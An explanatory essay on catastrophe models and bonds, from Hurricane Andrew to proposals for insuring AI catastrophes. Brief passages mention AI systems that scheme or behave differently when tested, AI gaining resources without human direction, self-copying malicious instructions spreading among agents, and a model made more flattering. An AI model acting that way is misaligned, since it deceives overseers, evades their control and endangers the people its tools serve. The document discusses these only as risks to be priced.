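# Catastrophe bonds and catastrophe models as tools for pricing AI tail risk

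## Hurricane Andrew and the spread of catastrophe models and bonds

The insurance industry uses catastrophe models and catastrophe bonds for rare, costly disasters. A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters and estimates how often losses of each size will occur. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their principal, the money they put in, if a defined disaster occurs. Both tools spread after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992. Several authors now propose using them for rare, very large losses caused by artificial intelligence, such as the losses if an AI system cripples a power grid in a cyberattack.

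### Why pooling fails for hurricanes

An insurer takes a small, certain payment from each customer, the premium, and promises to cover an uncertain loss. It can do this cheaply because it makes the same promise to many people. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, works through the arithmetic. Let each policy cost £100 and carry a 10% chance of a £600 claim, so that the insurer expects to pay out £60 and keep £40. An insurer with ten policies and no reserves fails if two customers claim, and the chance of that is about 26%. With a hundred policies, the chance that twenty or more customers claim is only 0.2%. (The larger insurer actually runs out of money at the seventeenth claim, so its chance of failure is nearer 2%, which is still a great improvement.)

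Car crashes are roughly independent. A crash in one city does not make a crash in another more likely, so a car insurer with a million customers can predict its yearly claims closely. The post uses flood insurance as its example, which is an odd choice because floods are not independent. If all hundred houses stand beside the same river, they flood together, and the insurer fails one year in ten however many policies it sells. Selling more policies makes the failure bigger. Insurers call the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once accumulation risk. In property insurance, it is a main source of tail risk, the risk of rare losses far larger than the usual ones.

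Insurers can pass some of that risk on by buying reinsurance, which is insurance against their own largest losses. They buy it in layers, each covering losses between a lower and an upper limit. Stipp (1997), in *A New Way to Bet on Disasters*, gives the example of a home insurer with cover for a disaster's losses from $100 million up to $400 million. The insurer bears the first $100 million and anything above $400 million. Reinsurers pool disaster risks from around the world, since events such as a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake are unrelated. This pooling works as long as no single disaster is large relative to the reinsurers' capital.

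### August 1992

Churney and Ma (2012), writing for the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, describe how fire insurers once marked their policies with pins on city maps to avoid having too many within reach of a single fire, and how insurers began doing the same for windstorms in the 1930s. Pinning was slow and large losses did not occur, so most companies had given it up by the 1960s and 1970s. Over the next two decades, the population density of the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75%.

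In 1992 insurers judged hurricane risk from their past claims, the premiums they collected and rules of thumb. The claims and premiums were poor guides, because the claims came from a quiet period for hurricanes and premiums had not kept pace with house values.

Karen Clark founded Applied Insurance Research, later AIR Worldwide, in Boston in 1987. Before the 1992 hurricane season, the firm's model estimated that a major hurricane striking Miami would cost insurers more than $30 billion. Clark recalled in PropertyCasualty360 (2016) that few people believed the figure or knew what a catastrophe model was. The industry thought a hurricane anywhere on the coast could cost it at most $7 billion. Hurricane Hugo's $4 billion cost in 1989 seemed reassuring, but its worst winds had crossed a thinly populated shore well north of Charleston.

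Andrew came ashore near Homestead, some 20 miles south of downtown Miami, on August 24. Within hours AIR told its clients that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. In *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, Clark admits hesitating before sending the number: "I don't think I fully believed the numbers". One underwriter at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, replied that the storm had hit "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base". The industry took months to settle the claims, which ultimately totaled $15.5 billion.

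Eleven insurers became insolvent, by Churney and Ma's count, and about thirty more lost much of their capital. The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) gives eight failures, Stipp gives twelve, and Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites at least eleven from official sources and at least sixteen over 1992 and 1993. State Farm Fire and Casualty, the country's largest home insurer, lost $4 billion and survived because its parent company put in new money.

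The reinsurers had been no more careful. According to Stipp, most had sold cover without an upper limit, because experts in the mid-1980s had estimated that the worst possible disaster would cost less than $10 billion. Many had also reinsured one another in circles. Company A would recover its losses from B, and B from C, but C had already passed the risk back to A.

Hurricane Andrew created the market for catastrophe models, although people often credit it with creating the models themselves. Clark had published the argument for simulating disasters in 1986, AIR was five years old when Andrew struck, and its main rival, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), dates from the late 1980s. Before Andrew, the insurance industry had not been willing to pay for either firm's product.

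Much of this history also comes from people who sold the models, and they tend to overstate what a single good estimate proves. When AIR released its figure, everyone knew where Andrew had landed and roughly how strong it was. The estimate tested how well the firm could count the houses in the storm's path and judge the damage, but not how well it could estimate how often such storms come, which an insurer needs to know to set a price.

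In November 1992, in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, Clark (1992) disputed the view that Andrew was a freak storm. Andrew was about as intense as Hugo but hit a more densely populated area. Dade County alone had more than half as many people as all of South Carolina. A severe hurricane in Long Island and New England, where one struck in 1938, could cost insurers over $20 billion. Clark told insurers to expect multi-billion-dollar hurricane losses every few years on average.

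Andrew was a rarer storm than Clark thought. Clark insisted that it was a Class 4, but the National Hurricane Center later raised it to Category 5, and only four hurricanes are known to have struck the continental United States at that strength since 1900. Clark was right about the size of the loss, though. Hurricane Katrina cost insurers $62 billion in 2005, and modelling firms now estimate that a repeat of Andrew on the same track would cost $70 billion to $100 billion.

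### Scarce reinsurance and new capital

After the storm, insurers wanted far more reinsurance than reinsurers wanted to sell. Stipp reports that insurers bid up premiums by as much as 100%. Froot (1999), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, compared the premiums on more than 4,000 layers of reinsurance with their expected loss, which is the average yearly loss. Between 1992 and 1993, premiums rose by three times the expected loss.

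These prices attracted investors, and eight new reinsurers opened in Bermuda with $4 billion from investment houses. One of them, Renaissance Re, started with $141 million, received over 500 requests for cover in its first two weeks, and made a profit of $96 million in 1994. The Bermuda firms were the most enthusiastic early users of catastrophe models. A model could estimate the losses on a new contract and show whether the same simulated storms would also cause losses on contracts they already held.

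Some national insurers tried to leave Florida altogether. Legislators limited how fast a company could cut its business there, and the state set up an insurer of last resort, which became Citizens. The state also created the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which reimburses private insurers for part of their hurricane losses.

None of this helped much with the very largest losses. Froot found that once a disaster had cost the industry about $8 billion, reinsurance covered less than 30 cents of each additional dollar of losses. A disaster of that size had about a 9% chance of happening in any year. A few insurers began trying to sell this risk to pension funds, hedge funds and other large investors outside the insurance industry.

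### The USAA bond

One of them was USAA, which insured American military officers and their families. It had lost $620 million to Andrew and could do little about its concentration in Florida and California, because its customers lived where the military sent them. USAA began looking at alternatives to reinsurance in 1993 and tried to sell a bond for the 1996 hurricane season, but the attempt failed. Few investors understood the bond, rating agencies had no criteria for it, and regulators had not yet agreed that investors could buy it without an insurance licence. The bond came to market in June 1997 and was one of the first of its kind.

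USAA was the sponsor, the party that buys protection through a catastrophe bond and pays for it. Between the sponsor and the investors stood a special-purpose company, Residential Re, which did no other business. The money moved as follows:

1. Investors bought notes from Residential Re, which held $400 million of their money as collateral, to be available if USAA had a claim.
2. USAA paid Residential Re a premium of $24 million, or 6% of the $400 million. The investors' yearly return, the coupon, came to 5.76% on top of LIBOR, then the standard interest rate for loans between banks.
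3. If no hurricane cost USAA more than $1 billion within the year, the investors would get their principal back.
4. If one did, Residential Re would pay USAA 80% of its losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion. A $1.25 billion hurricane would thus have taken $200 million, half of the money at risk, and a $1.5 billion hurricane all of it.

The trigger is the condition in the contract that releases the investors' money, and in this case it was the size of USAA's own losses. A reinsurer that has sold too much cover may be unable to pay after a major disaster, whereas Residential Re already held the full amount it might have to pay.

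Investors relied on AIR for the odds. The firm estimated a 0.97% chance that USAA's losses would reach the layer and a 0.39% chance that they would exhaust it, which gave an expected loss of 0.63% of principal a year. Investors received 9.1 times the expected loss, a ratio known as the risk multiple. Froot found this hard to explain because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, so in theory investors should accept a return not far above the expected loss. His preferred explanations were imperfections in capital markets and the market power of reinsurers.

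Reinsurers noticed the new competition. In 1996 California's public earthquake insurer was about to sell a bond more than twice as large when a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway offered ordinary reinsurance for less.

Investors asked for about three times the amount of USAA notes on sale, and within days the yield had fallen by more than a percentage point. USAA sold similar bonds in 1998 and 1999, and by the 1999 issue the premium to investors was down to 3.66%. The expected loss had also fallen, to 0.44%, because AIR had revised its model. USAA was insuring slightly more property than before, and on the 1997 version of the model the expected loss would have risen.

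Investors in USAA's first bond got their money back, but the Chicago Fed describes how those who bought a $100 million bond from Mariah Re in 2010 lost theirs. The sponsor, American Family Mutual, paid them 6.25% a year for cover against thunderstorms and tornadoes. Investors would lose one dollar of principal for each dollar by which AIR's estimate of the industry's losses exceeded $825 million. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, the estimate reached $836.6 million, which would have cost them $11.6 million. In November, AIR reclassified a Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro", which raised the estimate to $954.6 million and the investors' loss to the full $100 million.

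Investors have kept buying catastrophe bonds despite such losses. Sponsors issued an average of $1.2 billion of the bonds a year from 1997 to 2005, and a record $25.6 billion in 2025, according to Gallin (2026), in *Catastrophe bond issuance exceeds $11.3bn in record second quarter*. On November 17, 2026, Evans (2026), in *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*, put the whole market at more than $66 billion. No great hurricane has hit Miami itself since the market began. AIR Worldwide (2017) estimated that a storm like Andrew making landfall just south of the city would trigger 25 bonds and cost their investors $6.3 billion.

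### Why writers on AI cite hurricanes

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) takes Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes as precedents for bonds that would cover AI catastrophes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers of AI will need catastrophe models, as insurers of natural disasters do. The precedent is attractive because insurers once had almost no past losses from which to price a $15 billion storm, yet five years after Hurricane Andrew, investors were competing to take on that kind of risk at a stated price. Until Hurricane Hugo in 1989, no disaster had cost insurers as much as $1 billion.

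Although data on past losses were scarce, the modellers had about a century of records of hurricanes' paths and strength, drawn from ships' logs, newspapers and other sources. These records included the many hurricanes that hit nothing expensive. The modellers could also study how wind damages a roof. A modeller of AI losses has to find substitutes for both the historical records and the damage studies.

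## Catastrophe models and the attempt to build one for AI

A hurricane model has four parts: simulated storms with yearly rates, the property exposed to them, the damage each storm does to that property, and the policy terms that determine how much of the damage is insured. The historical records and damage studies available in 1992 supplied the storm and damage parts. A model of AI losses needs an equivalent of each of the four parts.

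### The four parts

The modeller first uses a program to generate thousands of imaginary hurricanes, each with its own track, size and wind speeds. The program gives each hurricane a rate, the average number of times it should occur in a year, so a rate of 0.01 means once a century. The modeller then adjusts the rates until the simulated storms together strike each stretch of coast about as often and as hard as real storms have.

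The exposure is a list of every building the insurer covers, with its location, construction, age and rebuilding cost. For each storm, the program works out the wind speed at each building and uses a curve to convert that speed into likely damage as a share of the rebuilding cost. Engineers draw these curves from past claims and experiments. Trout and colleagues cite an insurers' research institute that puts houses in a wind tunnel.

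Last, the program applies the terms of each insurance policy. Suppose a storm does 10% damage to a house that would cost $400,000 to rebuild. The damage is $40,000, so if the owner bears the first $8,000, the insurer pays $32,000. Adding up these payments over every building gives the insured loss for that storm. Repeating the sum for every storm gives a table of each storm's rate and insured loss.

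### From a table of storms to a price

Four storms are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Storm | Yearly rate | Insured loss | Rate × loss | Rate of a loss this large or larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | $1 billion | $0.10 billion | 0.154 (once in 6.5 years) |
| B | 0.04 | $5 billion | $0.20 billion | 0.054 (once in 19 years) |
| C | 0.01 | $15 billion | $0.15 billion | 0.014 (once in 71 years) |
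| D | 0.004 | $30 billion | $0.12 billion | 0.004 (once in 250 years) |

The fourth column adds up to an average yearly loss of $0.57 billion. The last column adds the rates from the bottom up. These totals lead to the exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability that losses will exceed a given size. Only storms C and D cost more than $10 billion. Their rates add up to 0.014, so losses above $10 billion occur about once in 71 years, a probability of about 1.4% in any one year.

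Suppose an insurer buys cover for the layer of losses from $10 billion to $20 billion. Storm C causes $5 billion of losses in the layer, and storm D causes the full $10 billion. The average yearly loss to the layer is 0.01 × $5 billion + 0.004 × $10 billion, or $0.09 billion, which is 0.9% of the $10 billion of cover. A reinsurer or bond investor sets a price by adding to this expected loss.

But suppose storm D really comes once in 50 years, a rate of 0.02. The average yearly loss from all four storms less than doubles, to $1.05 billion, while the layer's expected loss nearly triples, to 2.5%. The expected loss for a layer from $20 billion to $30 billion, which only storm D reaches, rises fivefold. The price of cover for the largest losses therefore depends most on the rate with the least evidence behind it.

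The chance of a hundred years without storm D is 67% if its annual rate is 0.004, and 14% if the rate is 0.02. A century of records without the storm therefore gives a modeller some reason to prefer the lower rate, but not enough to rule out the higher one.

### How well the models have done

People usually cite comparisons between a model's estimate just after landfall and what insurers finally paid. AIR did well on this test with Hurricane Andrew. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the modelling firms first estimated losses of roughly $9 billion to $26 billion, but insurers paid far more. The models simulated wind and storm surge but not the failure of New Orleans's levees.

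Even a perfect score on this test would not verify the rates, as was the case with Hurricane Andrew. Testing the rates takes centuries, and modellers revise them in the meantime, as AIR did for USAA's bonds.

Terrorism models are even weaker at estimating how often events will happen. Before the attacks of September 2001, insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies without charging for it. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), and they then cut back their cover or left the market. Modelling firms brought out terrorism models soon afterwards. These models estimate damage fairly well, because engineers know what a truck bomb does to an office tower. But there have been too few attacks to calculate their frequency from past data, so the firms ask experts which targets and weapons terrorists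 would choose. Unlike hurricanes, terrorists also respond to precautions, and an attacker who finds one building well guarded may pick another.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe an exercise the US Treasury has run every year since 2016. The Treasury writes a detailed attack scenario, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over several data centers in Virginia while malware hits a large cloud provider. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. Hundreds of insurers have to work through exposure, damage and policy terms for an event they have never seen, but they are not asked to estimate how often it will happen.

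For years, cyber models lacked good data even though cyberattacks are common. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, organizations rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and most kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and embarrassment. The models' results still vary a good deal. In 2023 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared three vendors' models of the worldwide cyber insurance market. Their estimates of the yearly loss that insurers should expect to exceed once in 200 years ranged from about $16 billion to about $33 billion.

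Trout is more optimistic about cyber insurance because the business is profitable overall, even with crude pricing. That is a fair point about ordinary claims, but it may not hold for catastrophes. Hurricane insurance also looked profitable in the quiet decades before Hurricane Andrew, and no cyberattack has yet cost insurers anything close to those 200-year figures.

### Did nuclear insurers manage without data?

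Trout's strongest example of pricing a catastrophe without loss records is nuclear power. Trout says insurers were pricing the risk with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s. They estimated about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while the latest government report at the time estimated one every 20,000. In 1979, after only several hundred reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

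This seems to support the insurers' figure, but one accident is weak evidence. A single meltdown in several hundred reactor-years is compatible with true rates from about one in a hundred reactor-years to less than one in ten thousand. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The insurers' figure was therefore too high by a factor of ten, and the government's was too low by a factor of five.

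The insurers' figure can be defended in two ways. Plants became safer after 1979, so the rate in the 1970s may have been closer to that figure, and "serious accident" may include events short of a meltdown. Both defenses are reasonable, but they suggest that the estimate was usefully pessimistic rather than "remarkably accurate".

Herbert Denenberg, who served as Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, gave such a figure at a 1973 licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant, working backwards from the premium. A premium also covers expenses, profit and a margin for ignorance, so this method overstates the risk that insurers saw. In 1983 the nuclear insurers refunded 37% of the premiums they had collected in 1973. Three years before the accident, Deitchman and King (1976), who both worked for an insurance broker, wrote in *Risk Assessment and Nuclear Insurance* that the industry's safety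 record had justified the insurers' early confidence. They reported that insurers had grown more willing to take on the risk, which had brought "significantly reduced rates and large premium refunds".

The limit in the contract protected the insurers when the accident happened. PropertyCasualty360's *New Dawn For Nuclear Insurers?* (2001) reports that American Nuclear Insurers, the industry's pool, paid the full $300 million on the property policy, which was the most it could have paid for damage to the plant. It also paid about $70 million over the years on liability claims, much of it in legal and transaction costs.

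For the nuclear insurers, engineering was a good substitute for loss records. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, points to their models of how accidents unfold and their regular inspections by specialist engineers. The insurers had a few dozen plants to inspect, and the plants changed slowly.

### The four parts for AI

CyberCube, which sells cyber risk analytics to insurers, published a framework for AI losses in September 2026. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) sets out the framework's six families of events.

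| Event family | Example in Hinton's account | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | Authors sue Anthropic over pirated books used in training | $1.5 billion settlement |
| Output generation failure | Deloitte Australia delivers a report with invented citations | Partial refund on a contract of about A$440,000 |
| Automated decision failure | Air Canada's chatbot invents a refund policy | The airline has to honor it |
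| Physical perils | A jury finds Tesla partly liable for a death involving Autopilot | $243 million award |
| Adversarial exploitation | Fraudsters fake a video call with an Arup employee's colleagues | $25.6 million |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | None | None |

The empty row matters most for tail risk. It covers cases such as a compromised foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on), which could affect every user at once. The other five rows mostly cover individual lawsuits and frauds, which insurers can pool in the usual way.

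Trout and colleagues go further into that row, with six sources of accumulation risk. Three are shared suppliers:

- **Cloud companies.** Three of them provide about 60% of the computing on which AI agents run.
- **Foundation model providers.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 80% of the market. In 2025 OpenAI made one of its models more flattering and withdrew the change a week later, after many users had complained.
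- **Makers of popular applications and tools.** Researchers found a flaw that exposed customer data and affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product.

Another source is a weakness common to all models, such as one that lets a malicious instruction copy itself from agent to agent. A court ruling could also widen liability for thousands of policyholders on the same day. The last source is interaction among large numbers of agents, which could reinforce itself as a bank run does. One guess is that no more than fifty people in the world study that problem full-time.

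They also give reasons for calm. Each provider runs several different models, most application developers keep another provider's model ready as a backup, and companies patch flaws quickly. Researchers have demonstrated the self-copying attacks, but no such attack has yet caused a major loss.

Neither list gives yearly rates for the events. Some researchers have tried to get rates from experts. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Each model combines estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage done. AI systems' scores on hacking tests are used to estimate how much AI would help. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts for the yearly probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could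 match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems.

That is the same fivefold jump as for storm D in the worked example. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a test conducted for the same study indicated that it already had.

**Exposure.** AI modellers have no equivalent of the list of buildings that hurricane modellers use. Market shares show that many companies depend on the same three providers, but not which policyholders do, or for which tasks. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks what share of agents rely on the same models, clouds, tools and data sources. As Hinton reports from CyberCube's framework, scanning a company's systems from outside can establish that it uses Claude but not what it uses Claude for, and an agent that summarizes memos is a very different risk from one that moves money. CyberCube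 expects even honest answers to questionnaires to be wrong or soon out of date. The model providers hold much of the missing information, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to get it by partnering with those providers.

**Damage.** This part of the model is easier to build because much of it can be borrowed from existing work. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a bioweapon or a massive cyberattack would do the kinds of harm that insurers already estimate in other scenarios, whether or not AI was involved. Past disasters also provide benchmarks. Trout puts the damage from the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 at about $10 billion worldwide and from the CrowdStrike software failure of 2024 at tens of billions. This approach works less well for harms without a precedent, such as a runaway interaction among millions of AI agents.

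**Policy terms.** CyberCube's framework includes a grid that sets the six event families against eleven types of policy, where an insurer can mark each combination as covered, excluded or unclear. CyberCube left the grid blank because the answers depend on each insurer's wording. Hurricane modellers can usually take the deductible and limit straight from the contract, but AI modellers must first guess whether the contract applies.

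None of this work produces an exceedance curve for insured AI losses. The epidemic estimate is the closest to a point on such a curve, but it measures deaths rather than dollars and covers all human-caused epidemics. SaferAI's models estimate both a rate and a loss, but they cover only cyberattacks and are not linked to any insurer's policies.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that much of the modelling "has yet to be built". They ask modelling firms and universities to write scenarios with defined events and estimates of once-in-100-year and once-in-250-year losses. They also want maps of which companies depend on which suppliers, and tests that run many agents together instead of one at a time. The scenarios and maps are feasible, but the once-in-250-year loss is hard to estimate because that requires knowing how often such events happen.

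### Tests in place of loss records

The main objection to building a catastrophe model for AI is that AI changes faster than loss data can accumulate. Trout and colleagues accept this premise. By their figures, the length of task that an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. New abilities can also change the risk before they cause any losses. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, which made any earlier estimate of how often AI-assisted attacks would succeed out of date.

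They reply that insurers can test the systems. In red teaming, testers attack a system to find the worst it can do, which puts a rough ceiling on the size of a loss. In a performance evaluation, they run it through ordinary tasks and count the failures, which gives a failure rate per task. Multiplying the size of a loss by its probability and the amount of use gives an expected loss for that system as it is today. The insurer then adjusts for safeguards and sector and adds a charge for accumulation risk.

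For everyday losses this is a good answer, and in one respect AI is easier than nuclear power. An insurer can run a software agent millions of times to see how often it fails, which nobody could do with a reactor. To be 95% confident that an agent deletes a customer's database less than once in a million tasks, a tester needs about three million trials without a deletion, which a computer can run. The result holds only if the trials resemble real use and the agent behaves the same way when it is not being tested. Trout mentions the possibility of systems "scheming against their creators", and a clean test record would prove little about such a system.

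The reply is much weaker for catastrophes. Testing an agent is like putting a house in a wind tunnel, which shows what happens to the house at a given wind speed but not how often the wind will blow that hard. An insurer can learn from tests that a certain malicious instruction defeats a certain agent, but not the yearly chance that someone will release such an instruction or how many policyholders' agents would fail in the same week. Trout and colleagues identify the charge for this accumulation risk as the most uncertain part of their pricing method.

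The people making these arguments often have a commercial interest in them. Trout and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. Its safety standard, AIUC-1, requires AI systems to pass regular performance tests, so the proposed substitute for loss records is close to the company's own product. (Trout finished the research behind the nuclear claim before joining.) Other co-authors work for insurers, for the broker Aon and for Moody's, which sells catastrophe models. CyberCube argues that insurers will make mistakes if they treat AI as an extension of cyber risk, and it is well placed to sell them the alternative. Trout and colleagues disclose their conflict over the standard, and these interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to what the proponents admit is missing than to their confidence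 that insurers can fill the gaps.

Carpenter and colleagues propose starting more cheaply, with an AI version of the Treasury's terrorism exercise. The whole terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and an AI version would at least make insurers work out which of their policies would pay. They concede that an AI catastrophe might be much larger than a terrorist attack and set off other catastrophes. The exercise would be useful for pricing only if insurers also estimated how often each scenario would occur, and if the results showed how much their estimates differed and were published.

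## Catastrophe bonds for AI: price, trigger and what the price would show

An investor in a catastrophe bond needs only the expected loss for one layer, not a whole exceedance curve, but nobody has a well-founded estimate of either for AI. Some authors see this as a reason to sell the bonds, because the price investors demanded would show how large they think the risk is.

### From expected loss to price

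The spread is what investors earn above ordinary interest, and the risk multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss. In the second quarter of 2026, new bonds paid an average spread of 6.63% at an average multiple of 2.29, according to the *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) by Artemis, a trade publication. That works out to an expected loss of about 2.9%.

Three years earlier the average multiple was 4.82. A bond with an expected loss of 2% would have paid about 9.6% a year then and about 4.6% in 2026. The price fell because reinsurance had become cheaper and investors were keen to buy. Hurricane risk doesn't explain the fall, because it is already included in the expected loss.

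Bodoff and Gan (2021) also found that the multiple falls as the expected loss rises. The riskiest notes of spring 2026 had an expected loss of 13.09% and paid 26%, a multiple of two. The safest had an expected loss of 0.13%, and since no notes that quarter paid less than 1.95%, their multiple must have been at least 15. Investors want some minimum return for tying up their money, however unlikely the disaster. Looking up a "typical" multiple for AI therefore requires first knowing roughly what the expected loss is.

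### Developers as sponsors

In January 2026 AI Frontiers published a proposal by Reti and Weil for bonds that AI developers would sponsor themselves. Weil is a law professor, and Reti runs a start-up that quantifies AI risk, a service these bonds would need. The money would move much as it did in USAA's bond.

The proposal is new in how it would set the coupon. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. An industry body could build the index from the work of existing evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would have to publish risk metrics and let in outside auditors.

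Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, toward the top of the historical range or above it because the risk is new. They calculate the payment as 2% + 4 × 2% = 10% at the low end and 2% + 6 × 2% = 14% at the high end. This counts the expected loss twice, because they take their multiples from Artemis, which defines the multiple in *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year* as the whole spread divided by the expected loss. By that definition, their 10% to 14% is a multiple of 5 to 7.

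| | Expected loss added on top | Usual definition |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment at a multiple of 4 | 10% | 8% |
| Yearly payment at a multiple of 6 | 14% | 12% |
| Cover that $50 million a year would buy | $357 million to $500 million | $417 million to $625 million |

The $50 million assumes that five large developers would each pay about $10 million a year. The error does little harm, since correcting it buys the developers more cover. The inputs are weaker, because no model produced the 2% and the $10 million is a guess at what companies that already spend hundreds of millions on safety and compliance might be willing to pay.

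Even $500 million is only a third of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic alone agreed to pay authors in a copyright dispute over pirated books, and five companies would share this cover for a catastrophe. Reti and Weil call their figure a floor and think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At their prices, a market of that size would cost developers $300 million to $700 million a year.

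The safety incentive looks small at the starting size. A developer with a fifth of the cover would have at most $100 million. Even if a bad score raised its annual payment from 10% to 14% of that cover, it would pay at most $4 million more a year, which is unlikely to change how a frontier developer trains its models. Requiring billions of dollars in cover would make the surcharge matter.

### A model of the price

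Another 2026 proposal, for "AI risk bonds", covers rogue behavior by present-day systems, such as exploiting a loophole in their instructions. Each developer would write its own definition of the event that releases the money. Auditors would rate the developer and its definition, and investors would decide what return they wanted. The proposal includes a small mathematical model of the investors' decision.

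An investor has one dollar. A safe asset turns it into r dollars. The bond turns it into R dollars if nothing goes wrong and into zero if the trigger is met, which happens with probability p. The investor's satisfaction from having w dollars is 1 − e^(−aw), where a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. If the bond were the better choice, investors would crowd into it and push its return down, so R settles where the two choices are equally good:

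1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR))

Solving for R gives:

R = −(1/a) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−ar))/(1 − p)]

Suppose a = 1 and the safe return is 4%, so r = 1.04. If p is 2%, R is about 1.078, or 3.8 percentage points above the safe return. If p is 5%, R is about 1.141, or 10.1 points above it. Once p passes about 35%, no return is high enough to attract the investor.

The model gets p from a bell-shaped curve of the AI system's possible effects on the world, with mean μ and width s. Investors lose their money if the effect is as bad as some threshold τ, or worse. Two propositions follow:

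- **The required return falls as μ rises.** Investors charge less for a system they expect to do more good.
- **The required return rises with s whenever τ is below μ.** Investors charge more for a system they understand less, provided a disaster is worse than what they expect on average. With μ = 0 and τ = −4, for example, p is 1.8% when s is 1 and 5% when s is 1.36. A developer could therefore lower its costs just by disclosing more.

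Both results are correct but unsurprising. They show that investors who believe a system is safer will accept a lower return. The model doesn't cover whether that belief is true or who decides that the damage has reached τ. It also assumes that the investor has no other wealth, so it leaves out the possibility that an AI disaster and a stock market crash happen together.

Another problem is that developers can write their own triggers. The proposal relies on investors to demand higher yields when a trigger is poorly defined, and they probably would if the definition were vague. But a very narrow definition means a lower τ, which makes p smaller and the bond cheaper for the developer. The cheapest bond would be one whose trigger is never met, and the people with reason to object to it are the future victims, who aren't party to the sale.

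### What should release the money

Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger, which differ in speed, in how much room they leave for dispute, and in basis risk, the risk that the payout does not match the sponsor's actual loss.

| Trigger | Speed | Basis risk | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Years | Low, if the wording also covers settlements | Fault, and whether AI caused the harm |
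| A measured event | Days or weeks | High | Little over the reading, a lot over what to measure |
| Losses across the industry | Months or longer | Moderate, since one developer's share may be unusual | Which losses count as AI losses |

Sponsors of existing catastrophe bonds mostly choose triggers based on their own losses. Artemis found that these bonds raised 81% of the money in the second quarter of 2026, against 15% for bonds triggered by industry-wide losses and 3% for those triggered by measured events. For a developer facing lawsuits, the nearest equivalent is a trigger based on court awards, but these are slow and the trigger is hard to word. One that covered only damages awarded at trial would have missed Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. If settlements count, investors will worry that the developer might settle generously with their money.

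An industry-wide trigger avoids arguments about which company was to blame, but it also means a careless developer's failures cost its competitors money. Parties can still dispute whether the trigger was met. Investors in Mariah Re lost their full $100 million after AIR reclassified one storm, and it is easier to determine whether a storm struck a city than whether AI caused a fraud.

The measured event is the fastest trigger and the hardest to define. Reti and Weil's example is an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold without human direction. Readers of AI Frontiers asked whether this would cover resources in an account in the name of a person whom the AI controls, systems from several developers acting together, or an AI helping someone obtain a biological weapon that a human then sets off.

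Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, conclude that AI catastrophe bonds have not appeared because there is no accepted trigger of this measured kind. For the failure of a foundation model that many companies use, they consider triggers such as an outage, a withdrawn model version and a suspended service. All are easy to observe, but none tracks insured losses well. A day-long outage could cost insurers very little, while a subtly faulty model that stayed online could cost them billions. Model failures have no rough scale of severity comparable to wind speed for hurricanes. Leung and colleagues expect bonds to be the fifth of six possible ways of handling the risk to appear, ahead of only a government backstop.

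The same mismatch between measured triggers and actual losses has already come up in cyber insurance. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025), which also suggests bonds for AI disasters, cites the CrowdStrike software failure as an example.

As a compromise, Reti and Weil suggest that a measured event could move the money into escrow, to be paid out only after a court confirms liability. This would stop the bond from expiring while the lawsuits continue, but victims would still have to wait for the court, and investors would want compensation for having their money frozen for years.

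### The pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of three-year pandemic bonds, which applied a measured trigger to a risk with few precedents. Together with $105 million of related derivatives, they could provide $425 million to poor countries during an epidemic. The safer notes paid 6.5 percentage points over LIBOR and the riskier ones 11.1. For a coronavirus outbreak, the conditions for a payout included a wait of at least twelve weeks, minimum numbers of deaths, at least twenty deaths in a second country, and evidence that cases were still growing.

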